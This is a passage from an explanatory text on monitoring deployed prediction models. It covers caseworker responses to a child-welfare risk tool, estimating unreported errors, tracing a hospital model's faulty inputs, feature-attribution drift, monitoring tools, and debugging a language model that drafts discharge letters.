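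The workers often had information that the tool lacked. One family's high score seemed to come mainly from the records of the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the tool had no record of the visit. Call screeners also knew that parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and that every report can raise the score.

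A developer can turn some of this knowledge into new inputs. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect it. The workers still found the categories too broad, since "parent/child conflict" covers both an ordinary argument and a dangerous one.

Other disagreements arose because the workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the tool predicted what would happen over two years. A supervisor who sees no danger in a teenager's truancy may override a high score and still accept that the teenager could later go into care, so it would be a mistake to count that override as a prediction error.

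The workers had little training in how the tool worked. The county gave them few details because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs to get the scores they wanted. They taught themselves by betting on the next score or by calculating it with and without a particular relative. Kawakami and colleagues found that the workers were mostly right about which inputs mattered, but sometimes wrong about their effect. For example, workers thought that a report with more people in it always got a higher score, but more children lowered it.

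One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 when they ran the tool again with no apparent change to the inputs. A good reporting channel should record observations like this. If the system saves the inputs for every score, an engineer can compare the two runs in minutes.

The workers also tended to disregard scores in the middle of the range, such as 10 to 14. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Those caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores. They did not oppose such tools on principle, but when they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

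This makes overrides harder to interpret. If staff ignore middling scores, their lack of objections isn't evidence that the scores are right. The reason someone gives may also be a justification they thought of after deciding, so the hospital should check it against the data before changing the model.

### Did the workers improve on the tool?

Whether workers in Allegheny County reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations depends on the measure. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had always followed the tool. In cases where workers had a choice, the county would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The workers, who saw the scores but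 could override them, investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. In their first analysis, the researchers found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. The county then supplied updated data and recommended different rules for excluding cases. With these changes, the tool's figure fell to 48.4% and the workers' rose to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also warn that such comparisons measure how well the workers predict the tool's target, which was not what the workers were trying to do.

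Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), which the county commissioned from researchers at Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The racial gap in investigations was 32% smaller in the later period, though this change was not statistically significant. The gap in how often the county opened a case for services was 92% smaller, which was significant. Other policies changed between the two periods, and the pandemic began during the second, so the tool may not have caused all of the reduction.

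These findings are compatible with those of Stapleton and colleagues, because a tool that would produce a larger racial gap than its users if it decided alone can still help them reduce their own. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children.

Allegheny County replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018 with one that had a new algorithm, different data sources and revised policies. Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and mentions that the department has advised other places considering similar models.

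### How many errors go unreported

Reports from users can't tell the hospital how many errors the model makes. Suppose that staff report 50 errors in a month, and that an error means a score that is clearly too high or too low for what is in the patient's record. A physician then reads 300 randomly chosen admissions from the same month and finds 30 errors, or 10%. The standard error of that figure is

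√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.017

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 6.6% to 13.4%. Among 10,000 admissions, that is roughly 660 to 1,340 errors. Even if all 50 reports were correct and concerned different patients, staff would have reported only about 4% to 8% of the errors.

If the number of reports doubles to 100 the next month, the model may have got worse, or a reminder at a staff meeting may have encouraged people to report more of its errors. The physician can find out which by checking a new random sample of 300 admissions, which should contain about 60 errors if the error rate has doubled.

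The reports are still valuable because they show where to look for errors. Suppose 20 of the 50 reports concern dialysis patients, who account for only 200 of the 10,000 admissions. The main sample contains too few of these patients to reveal a problem, so the hospital reviews the predictions for 100 randomly chosen dialysis patients and finds errors in 40 of them.

That implies about 80 errors among all 200 dialysis patients, or 8% of the month's total of about 1,000. Dialysis accounted for 40% of the reports, so they overstated the group's share of the errors, but they correctly pointed to a group in which errors are four times as common as average.

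Reports can be skewed for ordinary reasons. Dialysis nurses see the same patients several times a week and get to know them, while a temporary nurse on a night shift may not know that the reporting button exists. Staff also notice false alarms more easily than scores that are too low, because a false alarm sends a nurse to the bedside of a patient who looks well, while a low score attracts no attention unless the patient gets worse. If a ward reports nothing, the model may be accurate there, or the staff may be too busy to report errors.

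The hospital can estimate what share of errors its staff report by checking how many of the 30 errors in the random sample they had already reported. If staff report 5% of errors, they will have reported only one or two of the 30. After a year of such samples, the physician will have found about 360 errors, of which staff will have reported about 18, enough for a rough estimate.

### Judging a disagreement

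When a nurse disagrees with the model's score for a patient, the outcome often doesn't show whether the nurse or the score was right. If a patient with a score of 0.3 stays well, the score may still have been right, because about 70% of patients with that score should stay well.

Larger groups are more informative. In an earlier example, ward teams left 200 flagged patients untreated, and 10% of them deteriorated. The expected rate among all flagged patients without early treatment was 30%, so the nurses had correctly picked out patients at lower risk. But the 200 were still at much higher risk than unflagged patients, of whom only 2.2% deteriorated, so checking them again later in the shift would have been sensible.

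Many disagreements have simpler explanations. The model may have received a wrong or late laboratory value, which will be visible in the log. The nurse may have noticed something that nobody recorded, such as confusion. Or the nurse's judgment and the model's prediction may be about different things, as in Allegheny County. For example, the nurse may be thinking about the next hour while the model predicts the next day.

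Users can also be wrong, like some of the clients whose "superstitions" a consultant described to Hong and colleagues. The best response to such a belief is to test it. Suppose that a nurse says the model overrates patients with dementia. The data scientist finds 400 patients with dementia whom the model didn't flag, so no flag could have prompted early treatment that changed their outcomes. Their scores add up to 20, so if the scores are accurate, about 20 of them should have deteriorated, with a standard deviation of at most 4.4. If only six did, the nurse is probably right. If 19 did, the data don't support the belief, and the nurse may be remembering a few striking cases.

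Sometimes the hospital needs a physician's opinion, for example on whether a score was reasonable given the information available at the time. The physician should judge the case before seeing the score or the nurse's comment, because either could influence that opinion. A second physician should read some of the same cases, since experts often disagree.

### Why people stop reporting

When staff rarely override the model, they may agree with it, or they may only be deferring to it. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. On a ward, it could lead a nurse to neglect an ill patient whom the model hasn't flagged, or to order unnecessary tests for a patient it has wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on such advice. In a study by Kawakami and colleagues,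 one call screener reported following the tool more when in a hurry.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would help them. The number of overrides can therefore change while the model's accuracy stays the same. Overrides may fall because a ward is busy, or rise because people remember one bad prediction.

To measure deference, the hospital could ask nurses each month to judge 50 randomly chosen patients before seeing the model's scores. At a minute per patient, this would take 50 minutes of staff time a month. If nurses disagree with the model much more often when they judge first, many of the agreements in the log are probably due to deference.

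Managers can also make workers defer to a tool. In Allegheny County, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory labels. The workers did not know of any official limit, but several felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, and some followed it at times against their own judgement. One call screener told the researchers that the score never changed their recommendations, but later changed a recommendation from no investigation to an investigation while the researchers watched. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low for the mandatory label.

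Workers who overrode a mandatory label had to write an explanation, which was partly meant as feedback on the tool. They found this tedious and were not sure anyone used what they wrote. Some got replies, but these tended to explain why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," said one worker, and some gave up. These are the workers' accounts, and the analytics team might describe the exchanges differently, but a feedback channel fails if its users believe reporting is useless.

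The hospital should therefore acknowledge every report and later tell the person who sent it what the team did about it. If the team changes nothing, it should explain why and say what evidence it checked. A record such as a FeedbackLog, which links feedback to the changes it led to, makes these replies easier to write.

Too many questions will also discourage people. If staff had to spend 30 seconds rating every score in a pop-up window, 10,000 admissions a month would take them 83 hours, and many would soon click whatever closed the window fastest. Asking about one score in 50 would take less than two hours, and if most people replied, the answers would represent the whole hospital better. The hospital should also remove any question whose answers nobody uses.

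The people who receive automatic alerts can get just as tired. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners who had deployed models in fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. One described being woken at midnight by a drift alert and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad." Another pointed out that some apps are busier at weekends and asked how a monitoring system could tell that kind of drift from a real problem.

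All 13 considered data drift and model performance part of monitoring, and five also emphasised fairness, bias and model versions. They wanted clear alerts that suggested what to do next, and a way to find groups of cases where a model behaves unexpectedly. They did not want the system to retrain a model by itself, because they thought a person should make that decision.

The sample was small, and the researchers had recruited people who built monitoring tools or needed them. Two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells such a tool. The interviews are good evidence of what technical staff find annoying, but nurses and call screeners may want something different. A data scientist may want to see every input that has drifted, for example, while a nurse may only need to know whether to trust today's scores.

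### Getting a report to the vendor

At the hypothetical hospital, a nurse's report may go to a senior physician, then to the hospital's IT department, then to the vendor's support desk and finally to the data scientists who built the model. Details can get lost at each step, so the data scientists may receive only "Scores are wrong for some dialysis patients", which gives them almost no information for finding the problem.

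A more useful report would say that in November, two physicians judged version 3.2's scores to be clearly too low for 40 of 100 randomly chosen dialysis patients. It would add that one blood test was missing from the inputs for 31 of those 40 patients, but for only five of the other 60. The vendor can check each statement. The vendor needs the version number because customers often use different versions, as they do with Epic's sepsis model.

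The random sample also strengthens the hospital's position with the vendor. A vendor can dismiss a few striking cases as bad luck, or reply that the hospital chose the wrong threshold, as Epic did after the Michigan study. An error rate from a random sample, presented with the method that produced it, is harder to dismiss.

Privacy may prevent the hospital from sending the cases themselves. Practitioners told Shergadwala and colleagues that some customers want to keep all their data on their own servers and refuse to send it to an outside monitoring service, which makes faults harder to investigate. The hospital could invite one of the vendor's engineers to examine the real records on site, or send the vendor made-up patient records that reproduce the fault.

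Reports from hospitals to the vendor matter as well. Five odd cases at one hospital may look like chance, but a vendor that hears of five at each of 20 hospitals has good reason to suspect the model. The hospital will benefit only if the vendor collects such reports and warns all its customers. The contract can require the vendor to do so, to acknowledge each report within a few days, and to name a person who will answer questions. The EU's AI Act will also require the hospital to inform the vendor of serious risks.

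Hospitals are still discussing how much they can expect from vendors. Dyrda's *'AI is a living organism'* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) covers the views of two chief medical information officers, from Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians, on vendors' accountability once a system is in use. Until the vendor responds, the hospital can protect its dialysis patients by telling ward teams not to rely on low scores for them. The nurses who reported the problem should be told first.

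## Finding the cause of a problem in a predictive model

A nurse at the invented hospital reports that the scores on ward 4 look wrong. Several patients there were breathing fast and needed oxygen, yet the model rated them as low risk. Root-cause analysis means tracing a fault like this to the part of the system that produced it. The hospital should begin with quick checks that rule out many possible causes, and examine the model itself last.

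### Five checks, in order

The data scientist first tries to reproduce the problem, which requires specific cases. The nurse names a patient whose score was 0.08 on Tuesday morning. The log contains the inputs and the version of the model that scored them, so the data scientist runs that version on those inputs again. If the result were 0.41, the model would probably be fine, and the fault would be in the software that runs it or displays its scores. The result is 0.08 again, so the cause must be the inputs or the model.

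The second check is to run the previous version of the model on the same inputs. Each version needs its own data-processing code, because an update may have changed how the code handles missing values without changing the model. A score of 0.40 from the old version would mean that the latest update caused the problem. The old version gives 0.09, so the update isn't the cause.

Next, the data scientist compares the logged inputs with the patient's record. The nurse recorded 32 breaths a minute, but the model received 16. Since 3 November, 60% of the respiratory rates from ward 4 have been exactly 16, compared with 5% on other wards. The hospital's calendar of changes shows that ward 4 got new bedside monitors that day. The new monitors send the respiratory rate under a different name, which the data pipeline doesn't recognise, so the pipeline substitutes a normal value of 16.

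The matching dates could be a coincidence. To test the explanation, the data scientist changes the 16 to 32, leaves every other input unchanged and runs the model again. The score rises to 0.41. An automatic range check would have missed this fault, because 16 is a healthy respiratory rate. A count of missing values would also have missed it if it ran after the pipeline had filled the gaps. The log should therefore mark every value that the pipeline filled in.

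If the inputs had been correct, the fourth check would have been to find out which patients were affected. A ward can have more errors than others because of which patients are on it. For example, the model might make errors for 25% of patients with kidney disease and 8% of everyone else, on every ward. If 70% of ward 4's patients had kidney disease, its error rate would be about 20%, compared with about 10% on a ward where 10% had it. The difference would come from the number of patients with kidney disease, so an engineer who searched for a fault on ward 4 would find nothing. Comparing many groups will also produce some differences by chance, so the data scientist should confirm any pattern in a fresh sample.

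Examining what the model has learned is worthwhile only after that. The model may associate a blood test at 4 a.m. with danger, because doctors on most wards order tests at night only when they are worried. If ward 4 starts taking routine blood samples at 4 a.m., all its patients will get higher scores. The data scientist can test this by changing only the time of the blood test and checking whether the score changes.

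A complaint can have more than one cause. If nurses report 14 odd scores and correcting the respiratory rates fixes 11 of them, the other three still need an explanation.

### Why the fault may lie outside the model

The model on ward 4 worked as its developer intended, but a fault in the data pipeline had altered its inputs. Leest and colleagues call this unnatural drift. Natural drift comes from a change in the outside world, such as a change in who is ill. The two can look identical in a chart of the inputs, but retraining the model in response to unnatural drift would fit it to faulty data, and its predictions would be wrong once somebody repaired the pipeline.

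In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divide a machine learning system into five layers. A fault in any of the layers present in the hospital's system could have led to the nurse's complaint.

| Layer | What it contains | Possible fault on ward 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Steps that collect and prepare the inputs | The pipeline replaces respiratory rates with 16 |
| Inference | The model and the code that runs it | The server loads an outdated version |
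| Agentic | Planning and use of tools by an AI agent | None, because a risk model has no such layer |
| Serving infrastructure | Computers, networks and storage | An overloaded server delivers scores six hours late |
| Application and business | The screen, and the work that depends on the scores | The screen shows scores beside the wrong beds |

A common fault in the preprocessing layer is training-serving skew, where the code that prepared the training data differs from the code that prepares live data. For example, the developer may have trained the model on each patient's highest respiratory rate in the past day, while the live pipeline sends the latest one. Both are valid respiratory rates, so neither looks wrong on its own. To find the difference, an engineer can run the data from one old admission through both sets of code and compare the results.

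Data lineage, a record of where each value came from and which steps changed it, makes this kind of search faster. Practitioners in the studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed said that without such a record, engineers have to reconstruct the state of the system by hand after every alert. The hospital could begin by recording lineage for the ten inputs that affect the scores most.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

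When the data scientist examines the model, feature attribution can show which inputs produced a score. SHAP, the best-known method, uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed for dividing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. Each person gets the average of what they add to the total when people join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

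A model with two inputs, lactate (a blood test) and respiratory rate, shows how this works. The average patient's score is 0.05, and one patient's score is 0.30. To find the score with only lactate known, the method keeps that patient's lactate, substitutes respiratory rates from many other patients, and averages the resulting scores. The table also gives each score's squared error, which is used below.

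| Inputs known | Score | Squared error if the patient stays well | Squared error if the patient deteriorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Lactate only | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Respiratory rate only | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |

If lactate comes first, it raises the score by 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.15. If it comes second, it raises the score by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. Its attribution is the average of these two increases, 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.10 for respiratory rate. The two attributions add up to 0.25, the difference between this patient's score and the average score.

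The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so a model with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations. Many methods therefore estimate the attributions from a sample. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion et al., 2020) presents an algorithm that calculates them exactly, in a manageable time, for models built from decision trees. Hospitals and banks use many such models.

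### Dividing the error among the inputs

An attribution of 0.15 shows that lactate raised the score, but not whether that made the prediction more accurate. *Explainable AI for Trees*, the 2019 preprint of the same paper, addresses this by applying Shapley's idea to the model's loss, a measure of its error on each case.

With squared error as the loss, the calculation uses the last two columns of the table. If the patient stays well, lactate increases the error by 0.02 when it comes first and by 0.08 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, +0.05. If the patient deteriorates, the two changes are −0.18 and −0.32, and the attribution is −0.25. A negative attribution means that the input reduced the error.

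One patient's result reveals little, because even a good model gives some healthy people high scores. The average over many patients is more useful. If 30% of patients like this one deteriorate, as their score implies, lactate's average attribution is

0.3 × (−0.25) + 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.04

so lactate reduces the model's error. The hospital can plot this average for each input, week by week. A line that rises towards zero means that the input is becoming less useful, and a line above zero means that it is doing harm.

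Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long medical procedures would take, using the first of four years of records from two large hospitals. They then ran it on the next three years as if it were in live use. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical fault in a data pipeline.

The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed a clear jump when it happened. Knowing that a procedure was in room 6 improved the predictions before the swap and made them worse afterwards. Such faults barely change the overall error because they affect few cases. If two rooms handle 4% of all procedures and the error in those rooms rises by a quarter, the overall error rises by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

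The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. A short spike in the plot for general anaesthesia led them to a temporary fault in the setup of one hospital's electronic records. The plot for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, rose gradually over the years, probably because changes in technology and staff had altered how long one treatment for it took. Finding these problems is more persuasive than finding the planted fault, because nobody knew in advance which plot to look at.

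The experiment didn't measure how many false alarms a hospital would get if it monitored hundreds of these plots, or whether the plots would help engineers find faults faster. The conditions were favourable, since a procedure's length is known the same day, while many other labels take months.

The deterioration model has another difficulty, because ward teams act on its scores. If early treatment halves the share of these patients who deteriorate from 30% to 15%, lactate's average attribution becomes

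0.15 × (−0.25) + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ +0.005

Lactate now appears to increase the error slightly, although the blood test is as informative as before and the only change is that patients are getting better care. Before concluding that an input is causing the error, the hospital should compare the plot with what staff did, or analyze cases that the flags could not have affected.

### Monitoring attributions without labels

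A team can monitor attributions of the prediction from the first day because computing them requires no labels. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that does this and presents a change in attributions as a possible early sign of falling accuracy. The tool ranks the inputs by their average importance in the training data and in live data, then compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG).

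To calculate the NDCG, the tool lists the inputs in their live order but gives each one its importance from training. It divides the first value by log₂(2), the second by log₂(3), the third by log₂(4) and so on, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the training order. If the order is unchanged, the NDCG is 1. The calculation gives more weight to inputs that were important in training and to positions near the top.

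Amazon Web Services' *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a model for college admissions. In the training data, test scores have an importance of 0.70, grades 0.50 and class rank 0.05. In live data, the order is reversed. The NDCG, which compares the two rankings, is 0.69, and the monitoring tool raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

That threshold can miss very large changes. Take a hospital model with five inputs whose importance in training was 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If the most important input stops affecting the scores altogether and drops to last place, while the others keep their order, the NDCG is

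(0.25/1 + 0.20/1.58 + 0.15/2 + 0.10/2.32 + 0.30/2.58) ÷ (0.30/1 + 0.25/1.58 + 0.20/2 + 0.15/2.32 + 0.10/2.58) ≈ 0.92

so the tool raises no alert. It would also miss a change in importance that left the order the same. On ward 4 the problem would be even harder to see, because one ward has little effect on the average for the whole hospital. A team that uses this measure should calculate it separately for each ward and test the threshold by disabling an important input in a copy of the data.

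An alert from the tool doesn't identify which input changed. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log entry contains one combined number and no input names. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the tool publishes the importance of each input as a separate measure, so an engineer can check those measures next.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs other customers to open-source monitoring software combined with AWS dashboards. A hospital that keeps its own log of inputs, scores and explanations can change tools without losing its baseline.

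*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares all the attributions of individual cases, not just the average ranking. It applies the classifier test for drift described earlier to attributions instead of inputs. A classifier learns to tell from a case's attributions whether the case belongs to the old data or the new. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is using its inputs differently.

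Tracking each input's attribution has two advantages over simpler comparisons. A change in an input that the model ignores can't trigger an alarm, because that input's attribution is always zero. The method can also detect changes in two inputs that offset each other and leave the average score the same, because both attributions still change.

But the attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so, like other measures that need no labels, they can't be used to detect a change in P(y given x). Attribution drift is best used to decide where to look. The team can then use labels to find out whether the model has got worse.

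### How attributions can mislead

Explanation methods that rely on random samples can give different results from run to run, as LIME did for one of Hong and colleagues' participants. Lundberg and colleagues' exact algorithm removes this variation for tree models, but its explanations still depend on the reference patients whose values fill in for the unknown inputs. Age may look important if the hospital compares its sickest patients with all admissions, but it may hardly matter if the hospital compares them with other intensive care patients. A team that changes its reference group will therefore see attribution drift even if nothing else has changed.

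Correlated inputs can make the attributions misleading. The exact calculation for loss treats the inputs as independent, so it can combine one patient's lactate with another's respiratory rate even if no real patient has both values. The training data included no such patients, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but they still affect the attributions. Also, when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as two blood tests of kidney function, one version of the model may rely mostly on the first and the next version mostly on the second. The attributions then look very different even though both versions are equally accurate.

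A fault in one input can also change the attribution of another. In the earlier example, suppose the pipeline replaces the patient's fast respiratory rate with a normal one. The score with only respiratory rate known drops from 0.10 to 0.04, and the score with both known drops from 0.30 to 0.12. Lactate now adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its attribution falls from 0.15 to 0.09. An engineer who saw only the plot for lactate might suspect the laboratory, although the lactate value was correct.

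People can misread even a correct plot. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The researchers had hidden common faults in the data. For example, they replaced some people's missing ages with the average, 38, which created a false link between that age and high income. One participant noticed the odd peak at 38 but accepted it as real because the plot showed it so clearly.

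The fault on ward 4 is similar, because the pipeline had filled gaps with a plausible number. A data scientist who saw that a respiratory rate of 16 had an unusual effect could easily invent a medical reason for it. It is safer to use a plot to form guesses and then test each one by changing an input, repairing the feed or checking the original record. A nurse or physician should also look at the plot, because they are more likely to know when a pattern makes no medical sense.

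### What the tools can do in 2026

In 2020, the engineers in Hong and colleagues' study wanted to know how to test and debug a deployed model. Naveed and colleagues' review, from November 2026, is a good way to judge how much has changed since then. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and narrowed 7,186 results to 94 sources by screening them and following citations. Of these, 37 are academic and 57 are gray literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. They included an approach only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of real deployment.

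The review lists 60 tools, of which 24 are commercial online platforms, 22 are open source, six are research prototypes, four belong to cloud providers and four are companies' in-house systems. Most of the tools cover only part of a system. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four.

This result is less discouraging for a hospital with a risk model, because the agentic layer exists only in systems built on generative AI. A tool that covers the other four layers would cover everything the hospital has. But most tools cover far less. Many monitor only the model, or the model and its input data, so they would not detect a screen that shows scores beside the wrong beds.

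The tools are also much better at detecting problems than at finding their causes. Statistical tests, comparisons of distributions and alerts mostly run automatically. People still do most of the work of choosing what to measure and investigating problems, which includes reading logs, comparing groups of cases and interpreting attributions. Few sources in the review use feature attribution to find root causes, and even fewer (two) monitor changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

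Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources report each of 19 difficulties and how many offer an approach that addresses at least part of it.

| Difficulty | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the root cause across components | 31 | A few |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between monitoring goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
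| Labels that are late or missing | 15 | 8 |
| Telling real drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

The most frequently reported difficulty is among those with the least support, while twice as many sources address drift as report it. The last row may be less encouraging than it looks, because a source counts as addressing a difficulty if it targets any aspect of it, even if nobody has tested the result. For example, an attribution plot on a dashboard counts even if nobody can interpret it correctly.

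The evidence that the tools work is weak. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and 42 of those are gray literature. Another 24 report offline or controlled tests, only two of which were user studies. The other nine report the live evaluations mentioned earlier. Vendors more often cite how widely customers use their products. One claims more than 4,000 teams as customers, and another has monitored over 10 billion predictions. These figures show that people bought the tools, but not whether the tools find faults.

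The review relied on what its sources reported and did not test any of the tools. It also left out gray literature whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, so some commercial products may be missing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader review of 136 papers, found that automated and customisable tools were scarce and that researchers often overlooked practitioners' difficulties. The newer review excluded approaches without any link to practice, which may partly explain why it found more automation.

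Engineers can now buy or download software that continuously checks a model's inputs and scores and alerts somebody when they change. To find out why they changed, engineers would still do much of what they did in 2020, with better charts. A tool could have shown that respiratory rates on ward 4 were oddly constant, but connecting this with the new bedside monitors would have required a person who knew about the delivery, or a record of it that the tool could read.

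Human feedback, such as the nurse's complaint, is one of the less common inputs to the automatic detection tools in the review. In most systems, her report would therefore arrive by phone or email, and someone would have to match it to the right predictions by hand. The hospital can avoid this manual matching by attaching the prediction's identifier to every report.

Naveed and colleagues recommend extending such identifiers through every layer, so that software can follow one request from the raw data to the decision. The software could then use the order of events and a map of how the components depend on each other to rank the most likely sources of a fault. They also suggest that AI could read the logs, alerts and records of past incidents and propose causes for an engineer to check.

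They want researchers to test such systems by planting faults, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the operating rooms. A hospital can do the same before it buys a tool. An engineer could make a copy of the hospital's system and, in that copy, change the unit of one blood test, delay one feed by six hours and load an old version of the model. The hospital would then time how long its staff take to find each fault with and without the tool.

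## Finding the cause of a problem in a language model

The invented hospital also uses a language model to draft discharge letters. A physician reports a letter that told a patient to keep taking a blood thinner the ward had stopped. When the deterioration model gave a strange score, the data scientist reran the case and got 0.08 again, but rerunning the request for the discharge letter produces a differently worded letter, which may not contain the error.

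Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random from the likely ones. An engineer can turn the randomness off, but the text may still vary, because the number of requests a server handles together affects how its chips round their calculations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this with three open models that always chose the most probable token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of requests per batch changed the first token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the two runs had diverged for 25% of inputs. In the more precise float32 format, no run diverged.

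The data scientist therefore has to repeat the request many times. If the model makes an error in 10% of runs, the data scientist needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

The data scientist also needs a question with a clear answer, because there is no single correct letter to compare the draft with. Answers to "Does the letter list a drug that the ward stopped?" are much easier to count than answers to "Is this a good letter?"

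### Following one request through the system

An execution trace records, in order, every step the system took for one request. It contains the instructions, the documents the software retrieved, each call to another program and its reply, the model's version and settings, the server, and the final text. Any of these could have caused the letter to mention the blood thinner.

| Component | Possible fault | Test |
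|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New wording asks for "all medication", including stopped drugs | Rerun with the old wording |
| Retrieval | The software fetches the drug list from admission, not discharge | Insert the right list by hand |
| Tools | A pharmacy lookup times out and returns nothing | Compare the reply in the trace with the pharmacy's records |
| Model | The model adds a drug that most such patients take | Rerun the same inputs with another version |
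| Serving software | The server cuts off the end of long notes | Compare the text sent with the text the model received |

The trace shows that the software retrieved the admission list. The data scientist generates 20 letters from the admission list and 20 from the discharge list, changing nothing else. The blood thinner appears in 17 of the first 20 letters and none of the second 20, so the fault is in retrieval. Adding "list only current drugs" to the prompt might have hidden some of the errors, but the model would still have received the wrong list.

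*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 investigation into users' complaints that its coding assistant, Codex, had got worse. The Codex team had seen no sign of a problem in its own use or its main metrics. It rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The team also removed over 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on for some users, which left fewer combinations to check.

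The team found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the summaries accumulated. A bug in the software that constrains the output had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ruled out some possible causes, such as two extra line breaks that a software change had added to every request.

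OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, describes how in January 2026 they reported the cause of a slowdown, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. The first affected release came out on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

### Grading answers with another model

A physician can read 40 letters to test one explanation, but can't read 10,000 a month. The hospital can give each letter and the ward's final drug list to a second language model, the grader, and ask whether the letter lists a stopped drug. If the grader flags far more letters from one ward than from the others, the data scientist knows which traces to open.

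To check the grader, physicians judge a sample of letters without seeing its results and settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The hospital then calculates the grader's sensitivity (the share of faulty letters it flags) and specificity (the share of sound letters it passes). The overall rate of agreement with the physicians can mislead, like accuracy for the deterioration model, because a grader that never flags anything would score well if few letters were faulty.

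Suppose 5% of letters are faulty and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The share it flags is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. If a repair halves the true rate to 2.5%, the grader's figure falls only to 12%, and the hospital may conclude that the repair did little.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that comes from medical screening:

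corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. Prediction-powered inference, the correction used earlier for discharge letters, can be biased if the letters the physicians checked differ from the letters now in use. Lee and colleagues show that their correction avoids this bias as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

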